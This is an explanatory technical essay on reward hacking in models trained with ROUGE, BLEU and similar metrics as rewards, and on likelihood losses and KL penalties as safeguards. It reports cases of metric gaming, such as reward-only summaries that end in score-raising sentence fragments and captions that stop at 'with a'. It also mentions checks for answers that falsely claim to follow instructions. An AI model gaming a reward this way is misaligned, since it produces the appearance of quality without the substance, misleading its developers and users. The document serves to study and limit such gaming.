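# Mixing text-metric rewards with likelihood losses or KL penalties to limit metric gaming

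## Text metrics as rewards, and how a model games them

Human judgement is the measure people care about for machine-written summaries, translations and image captions, but collecting it takes a lot of work. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) estimates that even a simple manual check of summaries, at the scale of a large evaluation conference, would require more than 3,000 hours. Researchers therefore score machine text by fixed rules, most of which count the words and phrases it shares with a *reference text* that a person wrote for the same input. ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, works this way, and so does BLEU, its older counterpart in translation.

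Around 2015, researchers began using these metrics to train neural networks as well as to evaluate them. The model writes a text, the metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. The score then serves as a *heuristic reward*, a proxy for *true quality*, which is the text's quality as judged by human readers or some stronger measure. *Metric gaming*, or reward hacking, means raising the heuristic reward in ways that do not raise true quality. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) lists disfluent text with high scores among the known results of training on word overlap. Metric gaming remains a problem after the move away from ROUGE and BLEU as rewards, because much of current language-model training again relies on rule-based checks.

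Two safeguards are common. One adds a *likelihood loss*, which pulls the model towards the human reference texts. The other subtracts a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model drifts away from a frozen *reference model*, usually the checkpoint that training started from. Both keep the flawed metric and add a second term meant to keep the text good while the metric rises.

### Likelihood training and its mismatch with the metric

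A language model assigns probability to a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Write x for the input and y₁ … yₖ for the tokens of the output. The model is then a probability distribution over outputs, which reinforcement learning calls the *policy* and which usually carries the letter π:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × π(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "cat" 0.05 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". The probability of "the cat sat" is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001.

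Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters so that the reference texts become more probable. The quantity it minimises is the likelihood loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference text y*:

loss = −log π(y* | x) = −Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | y*₁ … y*ₜ₋₁, x)

For the three words above, the loss is 6.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, each token of the reference gives its own small correction, and training is stable and takes little compute. Most text generators still begin training this way.

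During training with a likelihood loss, the model always predicts the next word from the human author's words so far. At test time it predicts from its own words, some of them wrong. Because it was never trained to continue from a mistake, errors accumulate along the sentence. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this *exposure bias*.

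The likelihood loss and the metric also measure different things. The likelihood loss compares the model with one particular wording. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, point out that a document has many valid summaries, which differ in phrasing and sentence order, and that ROUGE, unlike the likelihood loss, allows for some of this variation. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, add that likelihood training never uses incorrect outputs, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer a slightly wrong output to a very wrong one. They reasoned that a model to be tested on BLEU might as well be trained on it.

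### What the metrics count

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. *Recall* is the share of the reference text's n-grams that also occur in the candidate text, and *precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. If an n-gram repeats, its number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the two texts.

Lin defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall for single words and for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the candidate gives precision. ROUGE-L combines the two into an F-measure, which is their harmonic mean when they have equal weights.

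BLEU starts from precision. In the form that *BLEU Deconstructed* gives, it is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where pₙ is the precision for n-grams of length n and BP is a brevity penalty that scales the score down when the candidate is shorter than the reference. Since the four precisions multiply, one zero makes the whole score zero. That rarely matters over a large test set, for which BLEU's inventors designed it, but a single sentence often has no four-word match at all. Wu and colleagues needed a reward for single sentences and replaced BLEU with a relative they called GLEU: pool all n-grams of length one to four, compute recall and precision over the pool, and take the smaller.

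Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the candidate is the same words in reverse, "mat the on sat cat the". All six words match, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.0. No pair of neighbouring words matches, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU are both 0. The longest common subsequence has three words (for example, "the sat the") and each text has six, so ROUGE-L is 3/6, or 0.5. Each text has 18 n-grams of one to four words (6 single words, 5 pairs, 4 triples and 3 quadruples), and only the 6 single words match, so GLEU is 6/18, or 0.33.

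The same arithmetic for a few other candidates, against the same reference (with ROUGE-L at equal weights):

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat the on sat cat the | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| the cat sat on the mat the cat sat on the mat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| the cat never sat on the mat | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
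| a feline was resting on a rug | 0.17 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and ROUGE-2 measures it only between neighbouring words. Both are pure recall, so neither penalises repetition or padding, and the doubled sentence gets full marks from both. ROUGE-L measures order over longer stretches but counts only the matches in a single subsequence. BLEU penalises padding through its precisions, but omission only through total length. GLEU is the hardest of the five to cheat by length, because it penalises candidates that are too long through precision and those that are too short through recall.

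None of the five metrics measures meaning. The sentence that contradicts the reference outscores the fair paraphrase on all of them by a wide margin. Lin gave a similar example in the original ROUGE paper, where the reference is "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score because each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. ROUGE-L scores them differently (0.75 and 0.5), but it also gives 0.5 to "the gunman police killed", the same score as "the gunman kill police", which reverses who killed whom.

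The metrics can still be useful for grading. Lin checked ROUGE against human scores for summarisers that took part in evaluations from 2001 to 2003, before anyone trained models on ROUGE. Such systems don't usually write reversed or doubled sentences, and among fairly ordinary texts, more overlap with a good summary is decent evidence of a better one. But training a model on the metric does not in itself keep the model's output ordinary.

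### Training on a score

BLEU and ROUGE are hard to train on directly because neither has a useful derivative. As RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* explains, these metrics can score a finished sentence but don't show how to change it smoothly to improve the score. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by changing the probabilities of whole outputs and treating the score as a black box.

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, the average score r(y) over the texts that the policy writes:

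J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

The score of a given text does not depend on the model's parameters. Only its probability does. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of J is again an average over the policy's own texts:

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

A computer can estimate an average over samples by sampling, often with a single sample. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, the simplest *policy-gradient* method.

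The raw gradient estimate is very noisy. ROUGE is never negative, so each update pushes up the probability of any sampled text that has some overlap with the reference, and learning depends on good texts being pushed up slightly more than bad ones. Subtracting a *baseline* b, an estimate of the expected score, reduces this noise by changing the weight to r(y) − b. This adds no bias as long as b does not depend on the sampled text. The extra term averages to b Σ_y ∇π(y | x), which is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1.

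One step of training then goes as follows:

1. Sample an output from the policy.
2. Score it with the metric.
3. Subtract the baseline.
4. Raise the log-probability of the output if the difference is positive, and lower it if the difference is negative, in proportion to the size of the difference.

Ranzato and colleagues interpret the update as ordinary likelihood training in which the model's own sampled word replaces the human author's word, with a weight that may be negative. A weakness of this update is that the score arrives only once, at the end, and the same weight applies to every token. If a summary scores well because of one apt phrase, the filler around that phrase also becomes more probable. This effect should average out over many samples, though slowly.

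The choice of baseline varies. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict the reward, and Wu and colleagues took the mean score of 15 samples for the same input. The most influential choice came from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Their baseline is the score of the *greedy* output ŷ, the text that results from taking the most probable word at every step, which is also how they ran the model at test time. The loss for a sampled text yˢ is

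loss = −(r(yˢ) − r(ŷ)) log π(yˢ | x)

If the greedy caption scores 0.30 and the sampled one 0.38, training makes the sampled caption more probable, with weight 0.08. If the sampled caption scores 0.22 instead, training makes it less probable by the same weight. Because the policy's own greedy caption sets the baseline, the method needs no second network to predict rewards. It raised the best score on the public MSCOCO captioning leaderboard from 104.9 to 114.7 on CIDEr, a caption metric that also counts n-gram overlap. Paulus and colleagues applied the method to summaries, with ROUGE as the reward.

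All of this work starts reward training from a model already trained on likelihood, because a random policy almost never writes anything that scores when the vocabulary has some 10,000 words and sentences run from 10 to 30 words. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time. They estimated that a likelihood-trained model effectively chooses among about 50 words at each step, while a random one chooses among all 10,000. The policy is therefore fairly fluent when reward training begins, and the concern is how much of that fluency it will keep.

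### What happens when the score is the goal

The update makes any habit that raises the score above the baseline more probable, whether or not it improves the text. In an early example from Rennie and colleagues, most of the gain in CIDEr in some runs came from captions that ended in fragments such as "with a" and "and a". They were training on CIDEr-D, a variant with a length term and a cap on repeated matches to prevent gaming, but neither stopped this exploit. The scoring did not count the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so captions were not penalised for being unfinished. Counting the marker eliminated the fragments completely, and this fix worked because the exploit was easy to see and had a single cause.

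A broader check is to train on one metric and look at the others. Rennie and colleagues did this for four metrics, starting from the same likelihood-trained captioner. The first row below gives its scores, and the other rows give the change from them after training on each reward:

| Reward in training | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
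| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

With the same algorithm and starting model, each reward produced the best result on its own metric. When the reward was CIDEr, BLEU or ROUGE-L, the other three metrics also rose, which looks more like real improvement than gaming. When the reward was METEOR, another overlap metric, METEOR rose by 1.8 points, but CIDEr fell by more than 10 and BLEU and ROUGE-L also dropped.

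Ranzato and colleagues saw a similar split in a model that writes headlines. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 under likelihood training to 16.22, but BLEU fell from 8.16 to 5.80. With BLEU as the reward, the model scored 9.32 on BLEU and 15.1 on ROUGE-2. Rewarding ROUGE-2 instead of BLEU therefore raised ROUGE-2 by about one point and lowered BLEU by more than a third. This is probably partly because ROUGE-2 measures recall and BLEU mostly measures precision, so extra words help ROUGE-2 and hurt BLEU.

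This evidence is limited because all four metrics count overlap with the same reference texts. A fall in one is only weak evidence that the writing got worse, and all four could rise even if people dislike the text. Paulus and colleagues warned that a model can raise a metric like ROUGE without improving readability or relevance, and they also had people rate their summaries. The next section covers those ratings along with the likelihood loss.

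### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The KL penalty needs a number for the distance between the policy and the reference model. That number is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions p and q over the same outputs,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The KL divergence between p and q is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the log-ratio of each output's probability under p to its probability under q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For text, the log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a training run can estimate the divergence from the samples it already has.

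Suppose that for some input a model can write only two things, a plain sentence and a string of keywords that scores well on ROUGE. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After some reward training the policy gives them 0.5 each. Then

KL(policy ‖ reference) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

KL(reference ‖ policy) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

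The two directions of KL differ most when the policy always writes the same output. Suppose the reference model writes the plain sentence with probability 0.9 and the keyword string with probability 0.1. If the policy always writes the plain sentence, KL(policy ‖ reference) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. If it always writes the keyword string, KL(policy ‖ reference) is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, a finite penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite in both cases, because the policy gives zero probability to something the reference model sometimes writes.

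The KL penalty uses the first direction, from policy to reference model. It penalizes the policy for writing text that the reference model would rarely write, but penalizes it little for dropping text that the reference model also writes. The likelihood loss uses the second direction, with the distribution of human writing in place of the reference model. Averaged over human texts, it equals KL(human ‖ policy) plus a constant that training cannot change. It penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to texts that people wrote, but does not determine how the remaining probability is divided among other texts, including keyword strings.

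## Adding a likelihood loss to the reward

A *mixed objective* runs likelihood training and reward training at the same time. For an input x with reference text y*, training maximises

J = E[ r(y) ] + w log π(y* | x)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the likelihood loss with its sign reversed, and w is its weight relative to a reward weight of 1. With a baseline b, the gradient is

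∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y | x) ] + w ∇log π(y* | x)

The reward term weights the log-probability of a text sampled from the policy by its score minus the baseline, and the likelihood term weights the log-probability of the human-written reference by a constant w. The reference therefore has the same effect on training as a sampled text that scored w above the baseline. If w is 0.017 and the baseline is 0.300, the reference counts as much as a sample that scored 0.317, although the reference would score a perfect 1 on the metric.

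### Which texts the likelihood loss reaches

The likelihood loss is computed one token at a time along the reference text. At each position, the policy converts its raw scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities. The gradient raises the raw score of the reference's next token by 1 minus that token's probability, and lowers the raw score of every other token by its probability.

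Suppose reward training has taught the policy to follow "the cat" with the keyword "mat" (probability 0.6), where the reference has "sat" (probability 0.1). The likelihood gradient is then +0.9 for "sat", −0.6 for "mat" and −0.3 shared among all other words. So the loss pushes against the gamed word, and pushes harder as that word becomes more probable.

But this happens only after "the cat", the opening words of the reference text. No reference begins "the cat mat", so the likelihood loss doesn't directly correct anything the policy writes after that. It can only help indirectly, through the network's parameters, which are shared across all contexts. Training on how people finish sentences will probably help the policy finish its own sentences better too. Most of the likelihood loss's effect on bad endings probably comes from this transfer, which the objective does not guarantee.

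The same limit applies when the loss is computed over whole texts. Suppose again that the policy can write only a plain sentence or a string of keywords, and that people always write the plain sentence. The likelihood loss then penalizes the keyword string only for the probability it takes away from the plain sentence. If the policy writes the keyword string with probability q, the loss is −ln(1 − q), which is 0.11 nats when q is 0.1, 0.69 nats when q is 0.5, and 4.6 nats when q is 0.99.

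Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive the general version. They consider two groups of outputs that do not overlap, only one of which occurs in the training data. If the model gives total probability β to the absent group, the KL divergence from data to model, which likelihood training minimises, is log(1/(1 − β)) plus a term for how well the model imitates the group in the data. In their paper the absent group is an old skill that the model may forget, but the algebra is the same if the group consists of gamed texts.

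For a given input, this formula applies the same penalty to any text that no annotator wrote, whether it is a string of keywords, a false statement or a good summary. The likelihood loss therefore discourages fair paraphrases as well as metric gaming.

### MIXER: from likelihood to reward, word by word

Ranzato and colleagues combined the two gradients in 2015, mainly to get reward training to work at all. They also wanted a gentler transition than a sudden switch from likelihood to reward. Their algorithm, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), divides each text at one position and applies the likelihood loss before it and the reward after it:

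1. Train on the likelihood loss alone for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 25 for translation.
2. For the next five epochs, apply the likelihood loss to all but the last few words of each text. The model writes those last words itself, the metric scores the result, and REINFORCE trains them. The best settings were two words for headlines and captions and three for translation.
3. Move the dividing point the same number of words to the left and train for five more epochs.
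4. Repeat until REINFORCE trains the whole text.

With headlines of up to 15 words, the handover takes about eight stages, or 40 epochs. At first the model writes only the last two words of a headline that a person began, so it is exposed to its own mistakes gradually.

Besides the gain on headlines, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on captions. Not all of this improvement came from the reward. Ranzato and colleagues also tested Data as Demonstrator, an earlier method that feeds the model some of its own words during training but keeps the likelihood loss and never uses the metric. It scored 20.12 on translation, achieving about four fifths of MIXER's gain, presumably because it reduces exposure bias. On headlines, though, only MIXER beat plain likelihood training, and Data as Demonstrator scored below it.

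The schedule's weakness as a safeguard against gaming is that the likelihood loss covers less of each text at every stage and none of it by the last, so nothing then pulls the policy towards the reference texts. This procedure produced the headline model that gained on ROUGE-2 and lost on BLEU. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of the schedule and to other settings such as the learning rate.

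### Google's translation system

Wu and colleagues used a simpler mix, with a constant weight on the whole text. They first trained a translation model on likelihood until it converged, which took about six days for English–French. They then refined it on the mixed objective for about three more days, until BLEU on a development set stopped rising. The reward was GLEU, with the mean score of 15 samples as its baseline, and the likelihood weight was typically 0.017. They added the likelihood term to stabilise training and did not present it as a defence against gaming.

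| Measure | Likelihood only | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–French, single models | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| BLEU, English–German, single models | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| BLEU, English–French, ensemble of eight | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| Human score (0 to 6), English–French, ensemble of eight | 4.46 | 4.44 |

The single-model figures are averages over eight models. The refined models gained about 0.4 BLEU on the English–German development set, but the gain did not carry over to the test set.

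Part of the English–French gain could also be achieved without refinement. At test time, Google's decoder could apply two corrections, one for length and one that favours translations covering the whole source sentence. On the development set, these corrections raised the likelihood-trained model from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU but the refined model only from 32.0 to 32.2, so refinement added 1.7 points without them and 0.8 with them. Wu and colleagues suggest that reward training had already taught the model to avoid leaving things out or adding too much, since BLEU and GLEU penalise both.

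Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences side by side. Human translations averaged 4.82 and the older phrase-based system 3.87. The refined ensemble had a higher BLEU score than the unrefined one, but raters scored the two about the same. Wu and colleagues gave three possible explanations: the sample was fairly small, the BLEU gain after ensembling (0.81 points) may have been too small for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what raters see as quality.

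A rough calculation helps to weigh the second explanation. Between the phrase-based system and the unrefined ensemble, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU should add about 0.14 to the human score, but the human score fell by 0.02. Noise in a sample of 500 sentences could hide a difference of 0.14, so the result doesn't prove that the model gamed BLEU. Still, the raters detected no benefit from the higher BLEU, and Wu and colleagues therefore left reward training out of their experiments on production data.

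Google did not report a run with the reward alone, so it is unclear what the likelihood loss contributed. The refined translations were no worse than before, but this may be because of the likelihood loss, because GLEU is hard to game, or because training stopped early.

### Summaries that people rated

Paulus and colleagues provide the missing comparison. They trained summarisers on CNN and Daily Mail articles and added the likelihood loss specifically to counter gaming. They reasoned that a language model's probabilities measure readability better than ROUGE does. Since the likelihood loss trains the policy as a language model, it should keep the summaries natural while ROUGE rises.

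They wrote the mixed loss as γ times the reward loss plus (1 − γ) times the likelihood loss, with γ = 0.9984. The reward was ROUGE-L, with the self-critical baseline. Reward-only and mixed training both started from the same likelihood-trained model. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk then rated summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, with five raters for each summary:

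| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reward-only training is a clear case of metric gaming, since its model scored highest of the three on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L but lowest on both human ratings. The mixed model kept slightly more than half of the ROUGE-1 gain and about two fifths of the ROUGE-L gain, and it had the best human ratings. Its lead over the likelihood-trained model is about 0.3 points on each scale, with no margin of error given, so it may be due to chance. Its lead of almost 3 points in readability over the reward-only model is much too large to dismiss.

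The most common fault in the reward-only summaries was a run of short, cut-off sentences at the end. In the paper's example, about a racing driver who missed the start of a Grand Prix, the summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with stray words and full stops. It still has the highest ROUGE-1 of the three summaries of that article, at 50.00, against 44.00 for the mixed model and 41.58 for the likelihood model. Each name or number in the fragments can match the reference, and ROUGE does not reward complete sentences.

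The mixed summary of the same article has no such fragments, but it says the driver was someone's team mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is false and makes little sense. The likelihood-only summary also contains an invented claim about a visit to Azerbaijan. This is weak evidence because it is only one example, but it is consistent with how the safeguard works. The likelihood loss trains the model to write text that reads like a summary, and likelihood-trained models of that period could already make up facts in fluent sentences.

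Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly. They solved this by going back to ROUGE-L, and did not report trying a larger likelihood weight. Changing the reward is a more direct fix for excessive length than raising that weight, because it removes the incentive to keep writing.

On a second set of articles, from the New York Times, adding the likelihood loss to the reward barely lowered ROUGE. ROUGE-1 was 47.22 with the reward alone and 47.03 with the mix, compared with 44.26 for the comparable likelihood-trained model. Paulus and colleagues collected no human ratings for these articles. Either the reward-only model gamed ROUGE less on these shorter summaries, or the likelihood loss did less to prevent the gaming, and the ROUGE scores can't show which.

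### When mixing raises the metric too

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the likelihood loss improved readability but lowered ROUGE somewhat. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) found no such drop in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Their reward loss is the expected value of 1 − BLEU over a small set of candidate translations that the model generates for each sentence. On a German–English test set, likelihood training reached 32.21 BLEU, reward training alone 32.45, and the mix 32.85. Repeated runs of their other models varied by only about 0.1, so the mix's advantage is probably real. For headlines, the mix also beat reward training alone on all three ROUGE variants on the validation set, most clearly on ROUGE-2 (18.05 against 17.34).

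One reason may be that Edunov and colleagues generated candidates with beam search, which keeps only texts to which the model already gives high probability, so training had few strange outputs to reward. With less gaming to limit, the likelihood loss would mostly protect against overfitting, which helps on any measure. They had no human ratings, so they could not test whether the extra BLEU made the texts better for readers.

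Even with the likelihood loss, each reward still favoured its own metric. Using ROUGE-1 as the reward for headlines raised ROUGE-1 on the test set from 36.53 to 36.96 but lowered ROUGE-2 from 18.10 to 17.61.

They also tried a version without a fixed weight, which applies the reward loss to an example only while the policy's likelihood loss on that example is no higher than that of a frozen, likelihood-trained model. Otherwise, it applies the likelihood loss. This version scored 32.79 BLEU, practically the same as the weighted mix. The frozen model's loss limits how much likelihood the policy may give up, so no one has to choose how many nats of likelihood loss to accept for each point of BLEU.

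A failed experiment from the same paper shows why the likelihood loss needs to be a separate term. Adding the reference text to the set of candidates led the model to give low probability to almost everything, with slightly more for the reference, and its own outputs became very poor. The reward loss allowed this because it only compares candidates with one another, whereas a likelihood loss directly penalizes low probability on the reference.

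### Why such small weights matter

The published weights can be compared once they are rescaled so that the reward's weight is 1. Google's 0.017 is already on this scale. Paulus and colleagues gave the reward a weight of 0.9984 and the likelihood loss 0.0016, so w = 0.0016/0.9984, or about 0.0016. Even at this small weight, readability was 7.04 with the likelihood loss, compared with 4.18 without it.

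The main reason is that the reward and the likelihood loss have different units. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1, and changing the training method usually moves it by a few hundredths. The likelihood loss is summed over all tokens of the reference, and the summaries in this dataset average 53 tokens. If the loss averages 2 nats per token, which is plausible, the total is 106 nats. Multiplying that by 0.0016 gives 0.17, which is still larger than the entire 0.036 gain in ROUGE-L from replacing likelihood training with reward-only training.

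What affects training is the change in the loss and not its overall size, so a better test is to ask how much damage to the likelihood would cancel out a given gain in reward. The reward-only model beat the mixed model by 0.0218 in ROUGE-L. At w = 0.0016, a loss that is higher by 13.6 nats cancels this advantage. Spread over 53 tokens, that is 0.26 nats each, which means that the probability of an average reference token falls by about a quarter. A policy that has got used to writing fragments could easily do that much damage. (The calculation is rough, because the ROUGE scores come from test outputs and training works on sampled ones.)

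The second reason is in the gradients. A single sampled summary might have a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, about thirty times the size of the reference text's weight. But these positive and negative weights largely cancel over many samples, while the likelihood loss always pushes the policy towards the reference texts. Once the policy almost always writes its greedy summary, the sampled and greedy scores are equal, so the reward gradient vanishes and only the likelihood gradient remains.

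How well a small weight protects depends on where the gaming starts. Suppose that the policy has a 10 per cent chance of slipping into fragments at every one of the 53 positions in a reference text. Each position then adds 0.105 nats to the loss, or 5.6 nats in all, and at w = 0.0016 the cost is 0.009 in reward. Now suppose that the policy decides at the first word, with even odds, whether to write a normal summary or a gamed one. The reference texts lose half their probability once, which adds 0.69 nats and costs only 0.001 in reward. The first policy pays about eight times as much as the second, although the second writes gamed text half the time. Cut-off sentences are a habit that can begin almost anywhere, which may be why so small a weight was enough to suppress them. (How the weight sets the share of gamed outputs is the subject of a later section.)

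By the same arithmetic, Google's weight of w = 0.017 was stricter. At that weight, a gain of 0.01 in reward offsets a rise of 0.6 nats in the likelihood loss, compared with 6.2 nats at w = 0.0016. That is about 0.02 nats per token for a 30-token translation and 0.12 nats per token for a 53-token summary.

These figures are not strictly comparable. A gain of 0.01 in GLEU does not represent the same change in a text as a gain of 0.01 in ROUGE-L, and a summary can vary in more ways than the translation of a sentence. The two teams also used different optimisers and learning rates. Google stopped training when BLEU on the development set levelled off, so either model may not have settled at the balance its weight implies. Edunov and colleagues weighted the likelihood loss at 0.3 and the reward loss at 0.7, which converts to w = 0.43. This weight is in different units from Google's because they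 divided the log-probabilities in their reward loss by the length of the text, so a value 25 times as large does not mean the weight is 25 times as strict.

### From gaming to forgetting

When large language models are trained, a likelihood term is now more often used to protect against *forgetting*, the loss of skills that the reward doesn't measure. OpenAI established this use with InstructGPT in 2022. The model was trained on a reward from a learned model of human preferences, and its scores on standard language tests dropped. OpenAI countered the drop by mixing in likelihood updates on ordinary pretraining text.

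More recently, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding an auxiliary "PTX loss" on hand-selected, high-quality samples during reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI. The loss is meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. The report credits it with better performance across a wider range of domains, but the passage doesn't give the loss's weight or any measurements of its effect.

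Moonshot dealt with gaming through measures other than the likelihood term. For instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length, a separate "hack-check" catches answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. In tasks where the model grades its own answers, some of the grading rules are meant specifically to eliminate reward hacking. A token budget penalises answers that run too long. This is only one recipe, so it doesn't show how common the likelihood term is today.

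The choice of samples matters because, according to the forgetting theory, a likelihood loss preserves what is in its data. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's idealised model, which has two kinds of behaviour and no reward, likelihood training on new data alone drives the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If old examples make up a share λ of the training data, that probability settles at exactly λ. A developer therefore has to know in advance which skills are worth protecting.

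The need for this protection in reward training is less certain than it was in 2022. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (likelihood training on example answers) across several datasets, model families and sizes. Supervised fine-tuning consistently caused more forgetting, while reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task with no noticeable drop on other tasks. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same contrast and attributes it to how far training moves the model from the original. The KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting with both methods. Supervised fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning when its training texts came from a suitable distribution, so the choice of texts mattered more than the type of loss.

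Both papers compare complete training methods, so their results may not carry over to a small likelihood term added to a reward. They still suggest that such a term could itself cause some forgetting if its texts are very unlike what the model would write. Hand-picked samples close to the model's existing style would be safer than arbitrary human references.

A PTX loss limits gaming less than the mixed objectives of 2016 and 2017 did. In summarisation, every article has a reference summary, and a gamed summary takes probability away from the reference for the same article. The samples in a PTX loss come from other inputs, so a model can game a format check on one prompt without lowering the probability of a good essay on another, except through shared parameters. Many tasks with rule-based rewards also have only a program that checks the answer, with no human-written solution to imitate.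 A KL penalty doesn't need one, because the reference model assigns a probability to any answer on any prompt.

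## Penalising divergence from a reference model

With a KL penalty, training maximises

J = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the frozen reference model and β is the weight of the penalty relative to a reward weight of 1. Because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, the two terms combine into a single expected reward:

J = E[ R(y) ], where R(y) = r(y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

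The penalty adds two operations to each training step, after the metric has scored the sampled output and before the baseline comes off:

1. Run the reference model over the same output. At each token, take the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's.
2. Add up these log-ratios, multiply by β and subtract the result from the score.

Unlike the metric's score, R depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient of J has an extra term, −β E[∇log π(y | x)]. This term is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, so the code can treat R as a fixed number.

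Take again the policy that follows "the cat" with "mat" (probability 0.6) more often than with "sat" (0.1). Suppose that the reference model gives "mat" 0.01 and "sat" 0.5, and that the two models agree on the first two words. Against the reference text "the cat sat on the mat", both three-word outputs match half the words, so ROUGE-1 can't tell them apart. With β = 0.1, the penalty can:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | Log-ratio | Penalised reward |
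|---|---|---|---|
| the cat mat | 0.50 | ln(0.6/0.01) = 4.09 | 0.09 |
| the cat sat | 0.50 | ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 | 0.66 |

The log-ratio of a single output can be negative, as it is for "the cat sat", which turns the penalty into a bonus. Only the average over outputs is guaranteed to be non-negative.

### From melodies to language models

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a default policy. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy as the reference model, and trained another using rewards based on rules adapted from a composition textbook. The model earned rewards for staying in key, starting on the tonic, resolving large leaps and repeating motifs. It lost 100 points for playing the same note too often, but gained only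 3 for a melody with a single highest note. Jaques and colleagues considered the rules an incomplete measure of good music, so they wanted the model to keep what it had learned from real songs.

Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and leaves the KL divergence unweighted, which is equivalent to β = c. They chose c = 0.5 by ear. In the version that most closely followed the objective, the share of notes that were excessively repeated fell from 63.3 to 0.02 per cent, and the share belonging to a motif rose from 5.9 to 73.8 per cent. The share of melodies with a single highest note didn't improve, probably because the reward for it was small.

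They also trained a model on the rules alone. The reference model gave this model's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about the same as for random choices among the 38 possible actions. The penalised models stayed above that level throughout 3 million training steps. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred all three penalised versions to the original likelihood-trained model. The rules-only model was not in the test, so the ratings don't show how much the penalty contributed.

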